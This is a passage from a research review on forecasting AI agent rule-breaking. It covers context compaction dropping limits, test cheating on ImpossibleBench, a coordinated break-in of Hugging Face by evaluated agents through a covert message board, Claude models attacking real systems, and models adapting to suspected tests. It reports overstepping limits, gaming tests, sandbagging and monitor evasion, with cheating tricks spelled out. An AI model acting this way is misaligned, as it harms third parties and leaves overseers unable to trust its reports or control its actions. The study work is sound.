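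A run counts as a violation if the agent takes an unauthorized action that changes something outside the agent. A program checks this against the recorded state of the environment. Thinking about an unauthorized action doesn't count, and neither does an attempt that the system blocks.

### Pressure, lost limits and an available action

Ying and colleagues varied the pressure on the agent, such as an urgent deadline, and whether a tool for a forbidden action appeared partway through the task. They also varied whether the agent could still see its restrictions. When the record of a long job no longer fits in the agent's context, the software replaces it with a summary and the agent continues from there, a process called compaction. In half of the runs, the researchers used a summary that kept the goal and progress but left out the restrictions.

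Five models did six tasks under all eight combinations, five times each, for 1,200 runs. The table averages over the two levels of pressure, so each figure covers 300 runs:

| | No forbidden action available | Forbidden action available |
|---|---|---|
| Limits visible | 0% | 9.33% |
| Limits lost | 0% | 55% |

The two zeros are weak evidence about the models. If an agent can't execute any forbidden action, its violation rate has to be zero, unless the environment contains a route that the researchers overlooked. No agent found such a route in 600 runs.

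The interaction measures how much more the loss of the limits matters when a forbidden action is available:

(55 − 9.33) − (0 − 0) = 45.67, or about 45.7 percentage points

If the two effects had just added together, the rate with both would have been 9.33 percent. The second bracketed term is zero by design, so the interaction equals the effect that losing the limits had on agents with something forbidden to do.

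Pressure raised the overall rate only slightly, from 14.5 to 17.7 percent. But half of the runs had no forbidden action available, so pressure couldn't have changed them. When a forbidden action was available and the limits were lost, pressure raised the rate from 49.3 to 60.7 percent. The effect was largest in GPT-5.6 Luna (from 36.7 to 63.3 percent) and slightly negative in MiniMax M2.7, though each of these rates comes from only 30 runs.

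The published totals for each task imply that all 28 violations with visible limits, the 9.33 percent, came from one of the six tasks. In that task, the agent had to recover a missing file using only its own lab's resources, and to report the task as blocked if the documented steps didn't work. GPT-5.6 Luna went to an outside source in 8 of 10 runs, DeepSeek V4 Flash and MiniMax M2.7 did so in all 10, and the other two models never did. This fits the earlier evidence that agents are most likely to break a visible rule when they have no honest way left to finish the task.

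Ying and colleagues then gave the same models ten new tasks, including refunding customers, replacing security keys and suspending abusive accounts. In every run, the agent was under pressure, could no longer see its original limits and was able to take a forbidden action. Agents committed violations in 62 percent of the 250 runs. The rate ranged from 20 percent in a task about granting access to 100 percent in the software task described above. When the researchers repeated all 250 runs with the same tools and pressure but with the original limits in view, the agents committed no violations.

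On the four tasks with the most violations, agents violated the limits in 87 percent of runs when the summary omitted them and in none of 100 runs when the summary kept them, so summarizing did not in itself cause violations.

The researchers deliberately left the limits out of the summaries, and some of the wording pointed toward the forbidden action. For example, the summary in the software task included the statement "a direct rollback target is available". An incomplete summary without such wording might produce fewer violations.

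### A propensity or a lack of information

The 62 percent figure is a poor estimate of how often these models would knowingly disobey an operator, because an agent that can no longer see a limit isn't choosing to break it. In the same ten tasks, the models knowingly disobeyed 0 percent of the time.

The figure still reflects some propensity, because models behaved differently after reading the same summary. In the task about abusive accounts, the original instruction was to recommend a response and wait, but the summary mentioned only that the accounts were ready for enforcement. Tencent's Hy4 asked the policy lead for approval, while DeepSeek V4 Flash suspended five accounts. Across the ten tasks, Hy4 committed violations in 30 percent of runs and MiniMax M2.7 in 92 percent. The models seem to differ in how readily they take a drastic step when they see no instruction against it.

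A forecaster can keep the two apart by estimating them separately. If q is the chance that the limit is still visible, v the violation rate when it is, and w the rate when it isn't, then

violation rate = q × v + (1 − q) × w

All three numbers come from an experiment with an email agent. The experiment was prompted by an incident in February 2026, in which an agent used by Summer Yue, who works on AI safety and alignment at Meta, deleted the contents of an inbox despite an instruction to ask first. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the same setup had worked in a test inbox for weeks, but that the agent lost the instruction in the real inbox.

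Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent based on gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete but not to act until told to. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. Afterward, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. The summary had kept the instruction in 25 of the 100 sessions, and only 2 of the 30 sessions with deletions were among them. So v is 2 in 25, or 8 percent, and w is 28 in 75, or about 37 percent:

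0.25 × 8% + 0.75 × 37% ≈ 30%

A summarizer that kept the instruction 90 percent of the time would lower the forecast to about 11 percent, if v and w stayed the same. The estimate of v is rough because it comes from two sessions. But when the researchers restated the instruction after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions, and missing information can't explain those deletions. In one session, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them, so a restated instruction may have conflicted with the changed task.

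### How often summaries lose the limits

Estimates of q vary widely. Wang and colleagues inserted short instructions into long records and found that summarizers kept 17 percent of them on average. Most of the summarizers were small or older open models, and the researchers had assembled many of the records from separate conversations.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on programming jobs with three rules against cheating, such as a ban on using the internet. On average, the first summary left out about one rule and the tenth left out about two, even though the models were prompted to include constraints that should persist. Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73.

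In 44 real coding sessions, summaries of the conversation lost 6 percent of users' instructions about what to build but 37 percent of those about what to leave alone. An agent can reread its files to see what it is building, but a prohibition may exist only in the conversation. The cheating that Salle and colleagues observed began before the conversation was first summarized, though, so lost instructions can't be why it started.

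Whether an agent follows a rule can depend more on the model that writes the summary than on the model that acts on it. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested company rules, such as a ban on emailing outsiders, by having three models continue from one another's summaries. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7 percent of runs with its own summaries and in 53 percent with DeepSeek's. In a larger comparison of seven models, compaction raised violations of company rules by 50 percentage points but violations of general safety norms, such as not destroying a live database, by only 6. Models often follow those norms without being told to, so losing the written instructions affects their behavior less.

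Chen also found no increase when the rule was in a system message that the software kept word for word. Before a long job, a forecaster should find out where the limits are stored, whether compaction can remove them, and which model writes the summaries. A short rehearsal may never fill the context, so it can miss the problem.

### Access to tests in coding

When a test contradicts the specification, the affordances that matter most are whether a coding agent can read the tests and whether it can change them. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) varied both. It altered the tests for 103 single-function problems and 349 tasks from real software projects to contradict the specification. One version changed a test's expected answer, and the other added a second test that required a different answer for the same input. The instructions were to stop and explain if a test was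 flawed and never to modify the tests, so any agent that passed had cheated.

On the software projects, the researchers compared three levels of access:

- **Editable tests.** When two tests contradicted each other, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly cheated by changing the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods.
- **Read-only tests.** Changing the tests no longer worked, which helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, but agents could still write code to fit them.
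- **Hidden tests.** Successful cheating fell to nearly zero, but agents also did worse on the original, solvable tasks.

An agent that can't see a test doesn't know what answer to fake, or even that the test contradicts the specification, so the result for hidden tests doesn't show that the agents had become more honest. Read-only access kept most of the benefit of letting agents see the tests, but its effect on cheating depends on how a model would otherwise have cheated.

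A model's preferred method of cheating can change too. *The Memory Trap* (2026), which examines how agents overgeneralize from harmless earlier interactions, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 cheated by editing tests at a rate of 21 percent in one condition and 68 percent in another. Read-only tests would have blocked far more of its cheating in the second condition.

### Instructions, ways out and the software around the model

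The wording of the instructions had large effects on the single-function problems and smaller ones on the software projects. All the figures below are for contradictory pairs of tests that the agent could read:

| Change | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions, single functions | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions, single functions | o3 | Over 85% | 33% |
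| Stricter instructions, software projects | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions, software projects | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to hand the task to a person, software projects | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to hand the task to a person, software projects | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The last change was to the agents' affordances. The strict instructions told agents to stop when they found a flawed test, but the software kept returning failed work and asking for another attempt, up to ten times, so agents were allowed to stop but had almost no way to do so. Zhong and colleagues then let agents end the run by submitting a set phrase that asked for human help. The effect varied by model and was much smaller for Claude Opus 4.1.

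The software that runs the agent also affects how often it cheats. On the project tasks, agents with a fuller set of tools solved more of the original problems and cheated more on the impossible ones. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the models had trained mostly with such tools. They also found more cheating on tasks whose original versions were easy, perhaps because a shortcut is an affordance only for an agent that understands some of the code.

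*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang et al., 2026) measured how often agents did more than users had asked, such as deleting an old file that held the only copy of some passwords. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7 percent of runs in Claude Code but only 1.1 percent in OpenHands, which asks before continuing. Agents in OpenHands completed slightly more of their tasks overall, so doing less work doesn't explain why they overstepped less often.

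A forecaster also shouldn't assume that an agent will ignore a permission it doesn't need. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) reports that agents commonly choose a more powerful tool when a weaker one would do, and do so more often after a temporary failure. A tool's name can also affect an agent's choice, as the renamed tools in PropensityBench showed.

The scores in *ImpossibleBench* are out of date, because they describe models from 2025 and rates have changed quickly since. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) reports that the share of apparent passes involving a violation on another coding benchmark fell from 73 percent for Claude Fable 5 to 11 percent for Fable 5.1, and from 68 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to zero for GPT-6 Astra. The effect of access should last longer than the scores, since no later model can edit a file it has no means of changing.

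### Routes missing from the list

To predict that an agent can't do something, a forecaster has to list every way of doing it. In FORGE-BENCH this was easy, because the researchers had written all the tools. An agent with a terminal can write new programs, so no list of what it can do is complete.

Some of the cheating in *ImpossibleBench* would have been hard to list in advance. One test required an error code to equal two different strings. GPT-5 defined a new kind of value that counted as equal to any string, so both checks passed. Claude Sonnet 3.7 faced a test that required different answers to the same question, so it added a counter and changed the answer on the second call. Neither model changed the tests. In the study by Ozer and Nti, GPT-5.6 also cheated without changing the tests, so a forecast based only on access to the test file would have missed its cheating.

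Researchers who measure violations have the same difficulty. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only where they can list the boundaries before a run. In *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026), agents proposed no out-of-scope commands once researchers had told them exactly what the task allowed. But the researchers could make those statements complete because they derived them from the correct solutions, which an operator writing permissions for a new job doesn't have.

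A forecaster who finds no forbidden route in the list of what an agent can do should still forecast above zero, because the list may be incomplete. If the forecaster is 95 percent sure that the list has missed no forbidden route, and thinks the agent would find and use a missed one about half the time, the forecast should be about 2.5 percent. Both numbers are guesses. In 2026, agents being tested reached outside systems that their developers hadn't meant them to reach. Confidence in the list should fall as agents improve, because a more capable agent can do more with the same terminal, and a list that was complete for one model may not be complete for its successor.

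## From tests to real systems

Most of the evidence so far comes from systems that researchers built for an experiment. In July 2026, an evaluation reached a real company. About 700 OpenAI agents, which OpenAI had meant to work separately on hacking exercises, jointly broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed the events from about 1,300 agent transcripts and a message board that the agents had set up. (Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research.)

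The agents were taking a test, and OpenAI had turned off some of the safeguards that its public models have, so the incident is better evidence about agents under evaluation than about ordinary use. But the company they attacked was real, and the transcripts show the agents' goals, what they could access and how they reasoned about the rules.

### The task, the access and the budgets

Each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves the break-in worked. The instructions allowed agents to exploit only one specified vulnerability and warned that any other approach would fail. The benchmark's developers estimate that in 30 to 40 percent of its tasks, the specified vulnerability can't produce the flag. They hadn't intended this, but it left many agents with no honest way to get the flag.

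Each agent ran in its own sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it from other systems, but all could install software from the same package repository. Agents looking for a way to cheat noticed one another's activity there and found they could leave messages by creating and naming folders. Of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched, roughly 1,200 used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. They also gained fuller internet access through another company's cloud sandbox, and one agent found working Hugging Face credentials that had leaked online.

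The agents' budgets varied, and some were large enough for an agent to run for days (OpenAI redacted the amounts). One agent with a large budget became a coordinator and assigned work to hundreds of others. Its recruiters looked for agents near the end of their budgets to try experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own tasks but might help the other agents. Agents with little budget left had less to lose, so this fits a forecast based on resource constraints. These limits were real, unlike the shortages described in PropensityBench's messages. But nobody varied the limits while keeping everything else the same, so we can't tell how much they mattered.

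### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark and concluded that the scorer would also read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the flag, so they started looking for ways to fake their transcripts or tamper with the scoring. They attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to find material that showed how the scorer worked.

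Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol agents classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The categories overlapped: 97 agents were labeled as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as seeking solutions or records of other runs, and 21 as trying to help other agents. They didn't have time to check these labels in detail, and GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation, so the exact counts deserve less confidence than the general pattern.

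The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version didn't read transcripts, so they could have submitted the calculated flags and received full marks.

### What the agents said about the rules

Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged the same limit, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

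More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase of the attack joined in. Agents typically found the board while looking for a way to cheat, so this figure isn't an estimate of how often agents in general would join such an attack.

The investigators describe one agent that refused entirely because it considered the activity malicious. Another continued the attack but decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the board whether it could email a dataset's owner to request access, and another agent vetoed this as social engineering. According to the messages, that agent had found the leaked credentials and the first way into Hugging Face's servers, so an agent can evidently apply one rule strictly while breaking a more serious one.

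No agent alerted a human. Between three and six considered it, but some thought it wasn't their job and others saw no way to do it. One agent found a private key in the logs and posted a warning on the message board instead.

### What each forecast would have predicted

The attack surprised people who study such risks, though it is easy to explain afterward. When the investigation began, Cotra already knew that several models had attacked Hugging Face, but later wrote that the natural assumption at that point was that a few agents had escaped separately and wanted to steal the answers. If an expert could misjudge the attack's scale and motive even after learning of it, we should be suspicious of any method that seems to have predicted it.

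A forecast from self-reports would probably have failed, because agents recognized during the attack that it was out of scope and would presumably have said so if asked beforehand. The internal research model ran about 95 percent of the attackers. Nobody could ask it afterward, because it was unavailable to the investigators and, according to OpenAI, to its own researchers. GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran the rest, later rejected every shortcut in Ozer and Nti's dilemmas.

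A forecaster who knew the route was blocked would have expected many attempts to cheat. One who suspected the models of seeking reward might also have expected them to investigate the scorer. But a forecaster who knew exactly how the scorer worked could have wrongly predicted that the agents would submit their calculated flags and stop, because the agents' incentive to learn more about the scorer depended on a false belief.

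Incentives also don't easily explain why agents risked their own tasks for others. One agent with a very large remaining budget agreed to end its run early because the result would help the group. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents' training had included collaboration in some settings, which might be the reason.

A list of affordances based on the system's design would have described isolated agents that could install packages. It would have missed the message board because nobody had meant the repository to carry messages.

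The record of earlier runs would have been the most useful. OpenAI says agents had used unsanctioned boards in training since May. In June, agents used the repository to leave messages, and on June 26 one gained administrator access to it. After heavy agent traffic caused an outage on July 4, OpenAI paused some evaluations, fixed the vulnerability and started a fresh copy of the repository. The new evaluations began on July 7, and within about 20 hours agents were leaving messages again. A forecaster with these records should have expected another board, though perhaps not an attack by 700 agents. The investigation didn't cover who at OpenAI knew about the earlier boards before the restart.

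The number of agents also matters, because it takes only one agent to start a board. If one agent in 10,000 would do so, the chance that at least one of 20,000 agents does is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^20,000 ≈ 86%

The other agents then only have to find the board, which is easier than inventing it. A low rate per run can therefore be a poor guide to what happens when thousands of agents can affect one another.

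A single agent can behave similarly when its task is impossible. AISI accidentally gave a model a hacking test with no solution, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems.

### Anthropic's four incidents

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models entered real outside systems. All four occurred in hacking exercises from the same outside partner. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. The prompts didn't specify which systems were in scope.

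Anthropic found the first three incidents, which involved six runs, in a search of about 141,000 transcripts from runs that might have had internet access. That is about one run in 23,500. If every run carried the same risk, a test with 1,000 runs would have about a 4 percent chance of including such a case. But the risk was concentrated in a few badly configured exercises. In a simulated copy of the exercise that led to the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80 percent of the time. A forecast based on the overall rate would have greatly underestimated the risk in an exercise like that one.

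The models had different beliefs about their targets, or at least expressed different ones:

| Model | What it said about its target | What affected whether it continued |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It was part of a simulation | An unambiguous statement that the target was live |
| Internal research model | It was in a replica of the internet, and later that it was real | Realizing that it was real, though most reruns continued |
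| Claude Opus 4.7 | It was a real company that was part of the exercise | Clues that nobody had authorized the attack |

(Anthropic has not yet studied the fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, in the same depth.)

In July, Anthropic explained the incidents known at the time largely by saying that Claude believed its targets were simulated. It now says that it shouldn't have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed", and the case of Mythos 5 shows why.

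### How much the belief in a simulation mattered

Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public repository of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. It repeatedly described all of this as a simulation.

The model had plenty of evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic showed each tool result from the run separately to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which classified 79 percent as coming from real systems. During the run, the model clearly identified incoming evidence as real only three times, about 1 percent of the time.

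The researchers then edited the evidence and reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to the upload. When they added signs that the system was real, the share of runs in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent. But it still took actions outside its sandbox in about 45 percent of runs, as before. Assuming that the model would hold back once it said its target might be real would therefore have led to a bad forecast.

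An explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the model from following its original plan, though in 22 percent of these runs it looked for a simulated way to upload the package instead. So the model's beliefs about its situation had some effect, but hints weren't enough to stop it.

An instruction can quickly lose its effect. The model stopped in 90 percent of reruns when a reminder about the scope of the task was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 percent after three more turns. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic suspects that the model kept going partly because it had already started. Questioning the model before the task begins wouldn't reveal that influence.

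Asking the model during the task wasn't reliable either. It acknowledged possible real harm in 13 percent of its answers, but in 27 percent when the researchers presented the question as a private note that operators wouldn't read. When the model admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56 percent of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7 percent of the time.

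In a separate AISI incident in July, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said attacking would harm real people. They found similar but less pronounced results in models from other developers.

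Newer Claude models did better in Anthropic's simulated copy. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions roughly 30 percent of the time. Each time, they first said, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so we don't know whether they would have done the same to a real target. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the newer models' awareness of being tested.

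### Metagaming

Evaluation awareness would be a problem for forecasts even if no test ever reached a real system. If a model behaves differently because it suspects it is being tested, its test results may not predict what it does in real use.

In March 2026, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI described a broader habit, which they call metagaming, of reasoning about scoring or oversight that isn't part of the scenario. For example, a model is metagaming when it reasons about whether hidden tests will run on its code. It can do this without concluding whether it is in training, a test or real use, and its reasoning about what earns a good score can be wrong, as it was for the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

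Metagaming increased on both alignment and capability tests while OpenAI was training o3 for capability, before any safety training. The share of runs in which the model said it might be in an alignment test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent on alignment tests and stayed at zero on capability tests. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase in metagaming, because metagaming also increased in a scenario where the length of the reasoning hardly changed.

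How much the model thought about being tested also depended on what it had to gain. When the researchers told it that scoring above a certain threshold would prevent its deployment, it reasoned more and more about the evaluation over the course of training. When they said instead that scoring below the threshold would prevent deployment, its reasoning about the evaluation did not increase. The first rule gave the model a reason to underperform, and this seems to have prompted it to think about the test.

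Later training affected metagaming unevenly. The table compares the last checkpoint from this part of o3's training with the version that OpenAI released:

| Scenario | Metagaming | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Deliberately underperforming | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% → 58.3% | Not given |

The first row shows an apparent success, but OpenAI says the model might have learned not to write down its metagaming. OpenAI is still working on ways to tell whether that happened.

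Metagaming was much rarer in real use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01 percent of sampled internal conversations with its coding agent and about 0.03 percent of sampled ChatGPT responses. These figures come from different models and a different counting method, so they aren't directly comparable with those in the table. But the gap is so large that the tests probably prompt a kind of reasoning that ordinary work rarely prompts.

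### How a suspected test changes the forecast

By late 2026, some models almost always considered the possibility that they were being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

That figure doesn't show how often the suspicion changed what the model did. In an audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used readings of the model's internal activity to look for cases where awareness of a test shaped a choice, and found them in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier Claude models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic gave little or no indication of whether these choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

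Evaluation awareness can make a model look safer in one kind of test and more dangerous in another. In the earlier formula, the advantage of a shortcut falls as the chance of getting caught, d, and the resulting loss, L, increase. A model that suspects it is in an alignment test may assume that someone will read everything it does, which raises d and discourages the shortcut. But if it thinks it is attacking a simulated company, it may assume that no one will be hurt, which lowers L and makes the shortcut more attractive.

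The effect on a measured rate can be large. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 1 percent of runs when it suspects an alignment test and in 10 percent when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96 percent of runs, the measured rate is

0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 10% ≈ 1.4%

If the model almost never suspects a test in real use, the rate there will be close to 10 percent, about seven times the rate in the test. Looking only at the runs without suspicion isn't an easy solution. A test with 1,000 runs would contain only about 40 of them, and they might be unusual in other ways. Some models may also suspect a test without mentioning it.

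### More realistic tests

One response is to make tests harder to recognize. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) advises developers to use realistic data and tool responses in tests, because inconsistencies can reveal the test. OpenAI also monitors its models during training and internal use, so it doesn't rely entirely on fixed tests.

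But realistic details may not be enough. Blandfort and Pawar's invented scenarios sometimes copied the look of a test without the pressure that produced the behavior. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no intended solution within its scope. The company has since added to its pre-release tests a misconfigured exercise with no solution in scope, but says other gaps probably remain.

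Another approach is to start from the record of a real run, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. The earlier steps are authentic, but another model has to invent the tool results that follow. The model being tested may also misbehave in the rerun mainly because the transcript already contains misbehavior. AISI used a similar method to test whether models would continue sabotage attempts. Claude Mythos Preview did so 7 percent of the time, while Claude Opus 4.7 never did. However, Opus 4.7 was one of the models that attacked a real company in Anthropic's incidents. Continuing sabotage and failing to check whether a target is authorized are different failures, so a clean result on a test for the first would not have revealed the second.

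Højmark and colleagues trained new beliefs into a model. This avoids one obvious sign of a test, but the tasks can still look artificial.

Records of real work don't rely on artificial tasks, but they rarely contain dangerous situations. After the July incidents, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, mostly from evaluations and training. A first scan selected 9.2 million for Claude to review. That review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Such a search misses anything its filters or reviewers don't recognize. One of Anthropic's newer monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated.

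Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even when the model's output describes the test as a simulation. Mythos 5's output also described its situation as a simulation when its targets were real.

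## Weighing the model against the situation

Much of the rule-breaking described so far came after honest routes were blocked, but a forecaster also has reason to consider which model is running. The strongest evidence for this comes from *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (Ozer, Demir and Akbas, 2026), in which 44 versions of AI models each received the same 60 coding episodes.

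### The same episodes for 44 versions

The versions came from six families (Claude, GPT, Gemini, Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi) and were released between March 2025 and October 2026. The 20 tasks, each with a contradictory test, came from Ozer and Nti's study. Every version did each task under three conditions, which were no pressure, a supposed history of three failures, and a threat of shutdown, but this time there was no note about an auditor. The researchers reused the results from the matching conditions for the seven earlier models, so GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating rate is 97 percent here rather than 86 percent.

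Agents cheated in 1,700 of the 2,640 episodes (64.4 percent). They changed the test file in eight of those, and in the rest they wrote code that passed the contradictory test, usually by special-casing its input. A human coder who didn't know which model had written the code agreed with the automatic scoring on 97 of 100 sampled solutions.

Pressure made little difference to the cheating rate, which was 65 percent without pressure, 67 percent after the failures and 61 percent under the threat of shutdown. The rate ranged from 0 to 100 percent across versions. The version explained 44.0 percent of the variance in cheating, while the task and the pressure together explained 5.2 percent.

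The 44 versions could fit more random variation than the 20 tasks and three kinds of pressure, so the researchers also predicted each episode using only other episodes. Knowing the version reduced the prediction error by 42 percent, compared with 1.5 percent for knowing the task and the pressure.

Ability doesn't explain the differences between versions. The code passed all four sound tests in 99.1 percent of the cheating episodes and 98.4 percent of the others, so nearly every agent could do the work.

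A forecast based only on the circumstances would have been the same for all 44 versions. A version's behavior in other episodes predicted whether it would cheat. Asking the models would have been much less useful. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 had both rejected every shortcut in Ozer and Nti's dilemmas, but here GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating rate was 97 percent and Claude Opus 5.5's was zero.

### Families and successors

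A version's record is harder to use once the developer replaces it. The table shows how much rates changed within families:

| Family | Versions before July 2026 | Versions since July 2026, in order |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 52–80% | 2%, 0%, 0%, 0% |
| GPT | 85–100% | 97%, 57%, 0% |
| Gemini | 58–100% | 100%, 87%, 67%, 13% |
| Qwen | 40–68% | 17% |
| DeepSeek | 32–95% | 60%, 43% |
| Kimi | 78–90% | 95%, 90% |

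Model family explained 31 percent of the differences in cheating rates between versions. Without the seven reused models, this fell to 25 percent, which could be due to chance. Most of the differences were within families, where the rate can change sharply from one release to the next. Claude Sonnet 5 cheated in 80 percent of episodes, while Claude Opus 5, released a month later, cheated in one episode out of 60. DeepSeek's rate rose from 32 percent with V3 to 95 percent with its reasoning model R1, released two months later.

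Ozer and colleagues compared three simple forecasts of a version's true rate, using the 38 versions with a predecessor in the sample. The mean error was 27.9 percentage points using the overall average, 24.4 using the family average, and 18.3 using the previous version's rate. The previous version's rate is probably the best of the three, although its advantage over the family average could be due to chance (95 percent confidence interval −0.3 to 12.4 points). An error of 18 points is still large for anyone deciding whether to trust an agent.

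Later versions generally cheated less. Within families, the odds of cheating fell by 71 percent for each later year of release, but the decline was not steady. The average version cheated in 73 percent of episodes in the first half of 2025, 77 percent in the second half, 74 percent in the first half of 2026, and 45 percent from July 2026 onward. Before July 2026, later versions cheated more. The researchers chose July as the turning point after seeing the results, so it still needs to be tested on later releases.

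Developers may have changed their training at about the same time. Newer models may also be better at recognizing a test, and these 20 tasks are fairly easy to recognize. In that case, the decline would overstate how much behavior has improved in ordinary work. Encouragingly, the versions with the lowest rates usually reported the faulty test to the user. Claude Opus 5 did so in all 60 of its reports.

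A company may not know that its record is out of date, because a product can switch to a new model without changing its name. Repeating the measurement is cheap, at least for short tasks. The 2,220 new episodes cost $121.99, or about $3.30 per version, and ran in about 11 hours on a personal computer.

### Twenty models on Gray Swan's scenarios

Findings from one study of contradictory tests might not generalize to other kinds of cheating. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan published results for 20 models on a more varied set of tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each agent cheated, averaged over the same 25 scenarios. The lowest rate was 0.8 percent, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

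Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1 percent of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 14.1 percent, Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. In one scenario, an agent that was asked to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

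The scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. If that makes 125 runs per model, a single cheat produces a rate of 0.8 percent, so small differences near the top of the ranking mean little. For Claude Opus 5.5, the confidence interval runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. The gap between 0.8 and 62.8 percent is far too wide to be explained by sampling error.

Results can also carry over from one set of tasks to another. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 67 percent of the coding episodes and 63 percent of the tracker's runs, while Claude Opus 5.5 had a low rate on both. But Claude Opus 5 cheated in 2 percent of the coding episodes and 14 percent of the tracker's runs, so its coding rate would have been a poor forecast for the tracker's wider range of tasks.

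### Why the share of variance isn't fixed

A factor's share of the variance depends on what the researchers varied and by how much, so the 44-version study does not show that the model matters eight times as much as the situation.

For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, with an average rate p, the total variance is p(1 − p). To find a factor's share, we take the variance of the average rates for its levels and divide by the total. Suppose two models work with and without mild pressure, in equal numbers of episodes:

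| | No pressure | Mild pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Model A cheats | 18% | 22% |
| Model B cheats | 78% | 82% |

The overall rate is 50 percent, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The two models average 20 and 80 percent, each 0.3 from the overall rate, which gives a variance of 0.3² = 0.09. The choice of model therefore explains 0.09/0.25, or 36 percent, of the variance. The averages with and without pressure are 52 and 48 percent, so pressure explains 0.02²/0.25, or less than 0.2 percent.

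Suppose the researchers stop applying pressure and instead remove the forbidden action in half of the episodes. When the action is available, model A cheats in 20 percent of episodes and model B in 80 percent. When it is unavailable, neither cheats. The overall rate falls to 25 percent, and the total variance is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. The models now average 10 and 40 percent, so the choice of model explains 0.15²/0.1875, or 12 percent of the variance. The average cheating rate is 50 percent with the action available and zero without it, so availability explains 0.25²/0.1875, or 33 percent. The share explained by the choice of model has dropped from 36 to 12 percent, even though neither model has changed.

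We can do a similar calculation for the 44 versions. One sentence giving the specification priority over the tests stopped the cheating in all seven models Ozer and Nti tested. If the new study had included that sentence in half of its episodes, and it had worked on every version, the sentence would have explained nearly half of the variance and the version only about 12 percent.

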